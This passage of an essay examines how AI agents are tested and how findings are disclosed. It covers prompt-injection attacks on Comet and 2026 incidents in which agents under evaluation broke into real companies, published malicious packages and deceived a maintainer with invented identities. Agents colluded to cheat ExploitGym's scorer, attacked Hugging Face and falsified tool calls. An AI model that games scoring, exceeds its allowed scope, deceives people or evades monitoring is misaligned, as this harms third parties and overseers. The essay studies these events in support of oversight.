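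Businesses and individuals who deploy an agent need to know its weak points to choose safeguards. Once the Comet findings were public, users could log out of Gmail before asking for a summary of an unfamiliar page, or use a separate browser profile with no logged-in accounts. In the summer of 2025, users had no such warning from the April test. A HubSpot customer who knew that a particular agent sometimes obeyed text in uploaded documents could require approval for that agent and let the others run without it. Without this information, the customer has to restrict all of them or guess. Willison similarly complains that sandboxing products are rarely documented well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

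Third parties are worse off, because they never chose the product. If an attacker had stolen a Comet user's emails in August 2025, the people who wrote them would have been harmed too. The April test would have been strong evidence that Perplexity knew about this kind of attack, but these people had no way of learning that it existed. Courts would decide whether the test made Perplexity liable, and they can sometimes order a company to hand over documents. But people who don't know about a test are less likely to start a case or ask for the right document.

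The record of an accident can also be incomplete. A reviewer at Botcrawl writes that Manus deleted images from 21 articles on his website, along with his logo and some software files, without being asked to delete anything. When he asked what had happened, the agent could account for only four files. This is one user's unverified story, and it does not establish that Manus often does this, but it shows why a victim would want the maker's earlier test results. The story would be easier to believe if outside testers had already seen the agent delete files without permission, and harder to believe if they had tried hard to provoke such deletions and failed.

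Finally, researchers cannot check whether a flaw has been fixed. When Brave's team found its flaw in Comet, it could not compare the attack with those from April, so it could not tell whether Perplexity had missed the flaw, fixed it badly or reintroduced it. The record also has to include the exact text of each attack. If a researcher had retested the misspelled attack with its spelling corrected, the agent would have refused, and the researcher might have wrongly concluded that Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

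### The case for keeping findings private

Developers have serious reasons not to publish test findings. A report on an unrepaired flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. Test reports also describe internal systems, and sometimes customers' data or a supplier's technology, that the developer may have promised to keep confidential. Testing also costs money, which matters more to a start-up than to OpenAI. Few small companies are likely to pay for even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Those that can afford only a modest test may fear that publishing the results will make them compare unfavourably with the large developers.

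The usual reply is that a company can publish a summary after fixing the flaws. This already happens with ordinary software. The forum company Discourse published Schellman's *CDCK 2025 Security Assessment*, which reports that testers found one moderate and one low-risk flaw in August 2025 and confirmed in September that both had been fixed. The summary is short and would give an attacker very little useful information. HubSpot follows the same practice for flaws outside its agents. On 29 January 2026, researchers told the company about a critical flaw in its open-source template software, Jinjava, that could let an attacker escape a sandbox and run code. HubSpot had patched its own systems by the next day, and on 2 February it published an account that named the repaired versions.

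Delayed summaries also address the objection about cost fairly well, at least for companies that have already paid for a test, because a two-page summary adds little to the bill. They address the objection about confidentiality if the tester leaves out names and internal details. But they would give companies no new reason to order a test, and a duty to publish might even discourage it. In the invented example, a rule that applied only to completed tests would give some of the 20 companies that tested privately a reason to stop testing or to hire a more lenient firm.

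Prompt injection is a harder problem because it may have no permanent fix. HubSpot could name the versions of Jinjava that no longer had the flaw. Perplexity could block the five attacks from April but could not promise that a sixth would fail, and a summary that called the problem "fixed" would have misled its users by August. An agent's maker would do better to publish how often each kind of attack succeeded before and after the changes, as Anthropic does for Claude, and to release the exact wording of the attacks once it no longer works.

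Even with that delay, some attackers would benefit, because they could adapt old attacks to agents whose makers had not heard of those attacks. But Brave and LayerX found ways to attack Comet within about three months of its launch even though the April report was private, and criminals could have searched the same public product for them. The report would have been most useful to users during those months.

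## The 2026 incidents: outside tests that reached real systems, and the Hugging Face investigation

In 2026, several tests meant to show whether AI agents were dangerous caused harm. Agents under test broke into real companies' systems, published malicious software and tried to deceive volunteer programmers. Some of the agents did this in environments that outside evaluators had built. The largest case, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, started in one of OpenAI's own tests. The people affected had not agreed to take part, and some did not notice.

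### The open connection in Irregular's environment

Irregular, which tested Codex and Astra for OpenAI, also builds environments for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

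Anthropic began looking through old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. It grouped them into three incidents:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
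- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

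Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts, and a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found runs that its full review had missed, including a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that few developers could afford such a search.

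Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since Claude had kept writing in its chain-of-thought that the real systems were simulated. It was somewhat reassured that the internal model, the newest of the three, had stopped unprompted. By September, its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers added stronger evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The internal model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the real incident by luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

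Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The open connection let the agents reach real companies, but it no longer explains why they kept going.

### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers because it wanted conditions close to those of a human attacker, who can download tools. It did not tell the agents what they must not do online.

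In ten runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth).

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers and invented identities to press one of them for approval. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

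AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. The team caught it through general security monitoring, since AISI was not monitoring the evaluation in real time. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI later tested Astra on a simulated internet, where it could not hurt anyone. This gave weaker evidence of how an agent treats outsiders than a live connection does, but a live connection puts those outsiders at risk.

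### Who had to contain the agents, and who noticed

| Test | Who ran it | Who had to contain it | Who noticed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's environment | Anthropic, with Irregular's help | Irregular, which built the environment, and Anthropic, which could have checked it | Anthropic, from old transcripts | More than three months for the earliest case disclosed in July; about eight for the January case |
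| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic | Six days after OpenAI learned of it |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI's security team | Ten days after the activity began, seven after detection |

Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. OpenAI reports that it learned of its model's part in the AISI incident from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alarm and one day before AISI's public report.

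Less is public about the incidents involving Meta's and Google's models. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had broken into a company during a test by Irregular. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar commentary by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

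The commentary counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. They include OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, which it reported to Australia after 84 days, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July. The tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts its discovery in late September, after Anthropic's large scan. The executive's own tally is over 80 incidents, but it is hard to check.

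Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real domain. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three could have involved an open internet connection, but the matching name does not explain a malicious package on PyPI.

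The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He has a point, because Irregular gave no dates or total number of incidents. The Record also criticizes Irregular for not saying whether the affected third parties were told, which seems unfair, because Irregular's post states that they were.

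Irregular's other clients need to know whether their own tests ran with the same fault. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the fault had affected anyone else. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that testing contracts should cover this situation, so that an evaluator that finds a fault months later can tell each client whether that client's runs used the faulty configuration.

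### The pause in outside testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, but kept outside cyber tests of unreleased models on hold while it drew up rules for evaluators. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the outside tests had resumed by 31 August.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for longer. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, during this pause. Judging by the dates, the pause may partly explain why AISI's evidence about Astra's attacks on a hardened network came only three months after the launch.

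On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testers. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky tests and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials and monitoring, and for when testers must stop and how quickly they must report an incident. The announcement itself did not set any conditions.

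### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, not an outside evaluator, ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a flag as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

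OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that should have isolated it from the others. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

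The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They turned to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. About 700 agents took part, and on 11 July they became able to run code on Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents then active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed they knew the attack was out of scope.

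About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were trying to get a passing score on a test, as Claude was in Irregular's environment. Claude got out through a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw.

### What six days at OpenAI could establish

On 29 July, the three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI initially planned for two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total.

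The extra days let the investigators test whether their records were complete. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete. The investigators also read the agents' unedited chain-of-thought and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

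The three investigators could not read every transcript in six days. Each would have had to read more than 70 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise the records, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. That sum is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

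Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that using AI agents for the analysis made their investigation less reliable. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies from the analysis agents but were not confident that they would have detected any. The investigation's broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the rough number of participants, are easier to check against the raw messages than its accounts of what particular agents intended.

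Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, but a skilful one would have been hard to spot. The investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

OpenAI also set limits on what they could investigate and publish:

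- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.
- The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a description of the scope and terms. It cut some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used.
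- OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

In return, the investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them say so. They wrote that it had not. This arrangement is better than the clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts that requires OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes anything. METR also took no payment.

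The investigators had several things that AAL-1 requires, including the chain-of-thought and interviews with staff. But they had six days instead of several weeks, and no stated standard to check the company against. They could establish much of what the agents did in one week of July. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI had been careless or had since fixed the problem.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

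METR had called for more extensive, independent investigations, according to The Decoder. Investigators would trace misbehaviour to its causes, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies addressed those causes. They would also assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that such work could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

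The August report was one of these narrower investigations. It established that agents given impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat, but that does not explain why so many were willing to attack another company. One researcher at OpenAI pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why they followed requests on the board, but the report's scope did not include investigating it.

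Anthropic has given METR terms that come closer to the proposal. Their agreement covers the four incidents in Irregular's environment and runs for eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

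Anthropic's changing explanation is a good argument for outside investigations. Its first account, a week after the review began, was wrong about why the agents had continued. Anthropic also found the January break-in only because it was preparing material for outsiders. But its own researchers corrected the first account, using experiments that an outside team could not have run without access to the models.

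### Why a test before release can come too late

A test shortly before public release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended for production, so a release test would not have covered it. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release.

However, earlier tests of the same kind might not have helped much. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and some of the model's agents still joined the attack in July. Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as serious as that of Mythos 5. Earlier testing also brings the danger forward, because evaluators have to contain the model when they know less about what it can do.

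It makes more sense for outsiders to inspect the containment before anyone runs the model. They could try to break out of the sandbox, and check whether the monitors raise an alarm and whether staff can shut the agents down. This is closer to a penetration test than to a model evaluation, and security companies have long experience with penetration tests. The essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* supports this approach, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

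An inspector might also have missed the unknown flaw through which OpenAI's agents escaped. But the agents then exchanged messages for days, and an inspector could have asked how quickly OpenAI would notice if supposedly isolated agents began to communicate. Agents had been using message boards in training since May, so the inspector might have found the answer in the logs before July. The essay warns that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, so passing such an inspection would be weaker evidence with each new model.

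The essay also calls for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability could encourage better containment without anyone having to inspect every sandbox. But it works badly when victims do not know they were affected, as with the two organisations that learned of the intrusion from Anthropic. Both inspection and liability would probably be needed alongside pre-release tests, which still matter for products that millions of people may use.

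### Safety rules for outside tests

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the agent, by default, in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, and to verify this before each evaluation. Beforehand, the evaluator should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution. During the run, a monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

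Prompts must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying that the agent has no access. An agent told that it has no access may conclude that a working connection is fake. Clear instructions prevented most of Astra's malicious actions in AISI's simulation, but they would not be enough for every model, given how Mythos 5 behaved in Anthropic's reruns.

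The rule about solvable tasks has the broadest support. ExploitGym contained many impossible tasks. In two of Anthropic's July incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go out of bounds. But AISI saw agents misbehave even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the tasks would remove only part of the problem.

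These precautions take time that evaluators often lack. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and individual runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic suggests that evaluators ideally test their sandboxes at length before starting, which is hard unless developers provide models earlier or accept later results.

Testing without internet access is also less realistic. Irregular argues that some attack scenarios lose their value offline because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions for unreleased models after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. This is a sensible safety measure, but it gives the developer more influence over how outsiders test its product. A developer could refuse a connection because it is dangerous or because the results might be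 embarrassing, and the public would struggle to tell which reason applied. Rules written by a body that does not sell models would reduce that problem.

On 16 October, NIST (the US government's standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and apply to both developers and evaluators. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that independent outside auditors assess an organisation's controls and monitoring, and that senior leaders accept the risk before a training run or evaluation starts. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

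The American guidance centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed. If a hidden message on a web page led an agent under test to attack a company, the attack would not count as a control incident, although the company would suffer the same damage.

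The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance is written for those who train or test agents and overlooks the organisations that the agents attack. The objection is somewhat overstated, because one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. Another is to share information publicly and, according to The Vanguard USA, to do so as early as feasible, where appropriate. But victims can't enforce voluntary practices, and those who don't detect an intrusion themselves still depend on the tester or developer to notice it and tell them.

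## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators much more access in an essay urging AI developers to slow down. As a first step, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, offering "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A month later, METR had a team inside Anthropic on roughly those terms. OpenAI signed its agreements in November, but they give evaluators considerably less access.

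### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exceptions: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae. The rest of METR's staff, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects, are not part of the arrangement.

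METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR has similar publication rights and near-employee access.

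Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories set in advance, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

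Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound more independent than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank does not choose who comes, whereas Anthropic chose METR. The team is also smaller. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs writes that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Small teams do find real faults, as METR's earlier work at both companies shows. But if six people find nothing in a company of this size, the most likely explanation may be that the faults were in places they did not check.

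### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The deal, announced on 18 September, covers red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which evaluators funded by donations are unlikely to match. One company's average annual share would pay for more than 300 of the lowest-level audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale, even at the top of their price estimate.

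Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators' pay should not depend on what they find. The letter does not rule out companies paying their evaluators, so Anthropic's funding of Accenture doesn't by itself breach the conditions.

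The condition about other business is more of a problem. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic presented it as an advantage that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, because this work shows how customers use the technology. The work also gives Accenture an interest in those customers continuing to buy. If Accenture installs Claude for its clients, it would have reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and a damning report could cost it sales. Whether Accenture meets the letter's condition therefore depends on how much of its consulting involves Claude.

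Accenture also fits poorly with the conditions Anthropic published in October, which require evaluators to have expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence from the company they assess. In September, Anthropic had promised Accenture's evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". By October, it described every partnership except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

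METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Such gifts can be valuable, as were the credits OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this answer doesn't cover investors.

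I'd expect no evaluator of this kind to be wholly independent, because it needs the companies' permission to do its work at all.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight. One organisation, METR, has worked on the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluation inside Anthropic and two rounds of work inside OpenAI. If its methods fail to detect a certain kind of problem, outsiders could miss that problem at both companies.

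### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had let outside evaluators work inside the company before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misaligned behaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the arrangement. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. In March, METR had disclosed that one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems.

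The pilot found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches, so the public must rely on OpenAI's account, as it must rely on Perplexity's for the repairs to Comet. OpenAI's statement also does not cover flaws outside its production safeguards, so some may remain.

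OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. In those ten weeks, OpenAI released Astra, which powers Codex. The summary was also partly out of date because it covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI had been expanding that system while the researchers were testing it.

OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no right to disclose those redactions independently. The Hugging Face investigators, however, who agreed on their terms eight days after the pilot began, could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that, according to the evaluators, the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

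The technical details could help an attacker or an agent, which is a good reason to withhold them. But that risk does not explain why the evaluators couldn't disclose that OpenAI had removed something.

### The four agreements of November

On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is that a developer should have time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

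Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work within OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total. By comparison, Apollo had three days to test Astra. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

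METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, so a badly designed task can teach the model to cheat. METR will examine saved versions of the model from different stages of the run to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

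Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a narrower task. It will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests to find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. The review is due to start in early December and last six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

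Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that its client might one day buy is still an unusual choice of assessor.

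The table compares these arrangements with the earlier ones. "Slack" is the messaging service that OpenAI's employees use.

| Arrangement | Scope and length | Models and code | Staff and internal messages | Who pays | Who may redact | May the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; length unclear | Systems open to risk teams; no model architecture | Staff may talk as to a colleague; messages unclear | METR | Anthropic, in set categories | Yes, and may dispute them |
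| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards; length unclear | Near-employee access promised; details open | Talks with staff promised; messages unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal monitoring; three weeks | Internal code; models unclear | Some technical staff; messages unclear | METR took no pay; Redwood unclear | OpenAI | No |
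| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion by models; four months | Selected models and training checkpoints; code unclear | Approved staff; no Slack | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential material | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | One large training run; length unclear | Checkpoints and records of that run; code unclear | Staff unclear; no Slack | METR | Unclear | Unclear |
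| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts | Approved researchers; no Slack | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI, for non-public information | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Debugging of training runs; length unclear | Models' internal workings; code unclear | Staff unclear; no Slack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

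OpenAI says in its general description of the programme that assessors may receive source code, among other resources, depending on what each evaluation needs, so some of the four may not get it.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic shows how much material a company can remove without vetoing anything. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The study began before Amodei's pledge and is separate from the embedded evaluation, but it is the most detailed published result of deep access to either company.

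METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Other experts especially need to see the evidence because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several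 possible obstacles to further progress, so an expert who suspects that METR has overlooked one can't check.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second argument is serious, but an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions it explains. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to redact, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

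The terms for METR's embedded team look better because they limit redactions to narrow categories, rather than allowing them for non-public information in general. How much better depends on how those categories are defined. Anthropic has named computing power and training among the subjects it considers commercially sensitive, and a report on the pace of its research could hardly avoid either.

Even so, the access was useful. An earlier estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR reached a higher figure because it included data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The public at least learned that the data had changed the evaluators' minds.

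OpenAI's agreements contain a different restriction. Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and can read that model's unedited chain-of-thought. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's 2025 contracts had a similar restriction on publication. Under Transluce's terms, the Hugging Face investigators could not have published what they learned about the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

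In other ways, the new agreements give assessors more freedom to publish than the 2025 excerpts did. Apollo reports that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, except for the restrictions on internal models and non-public information, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI's governance but separate from the staff who imposed the restriction.

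### Access short of the pledge

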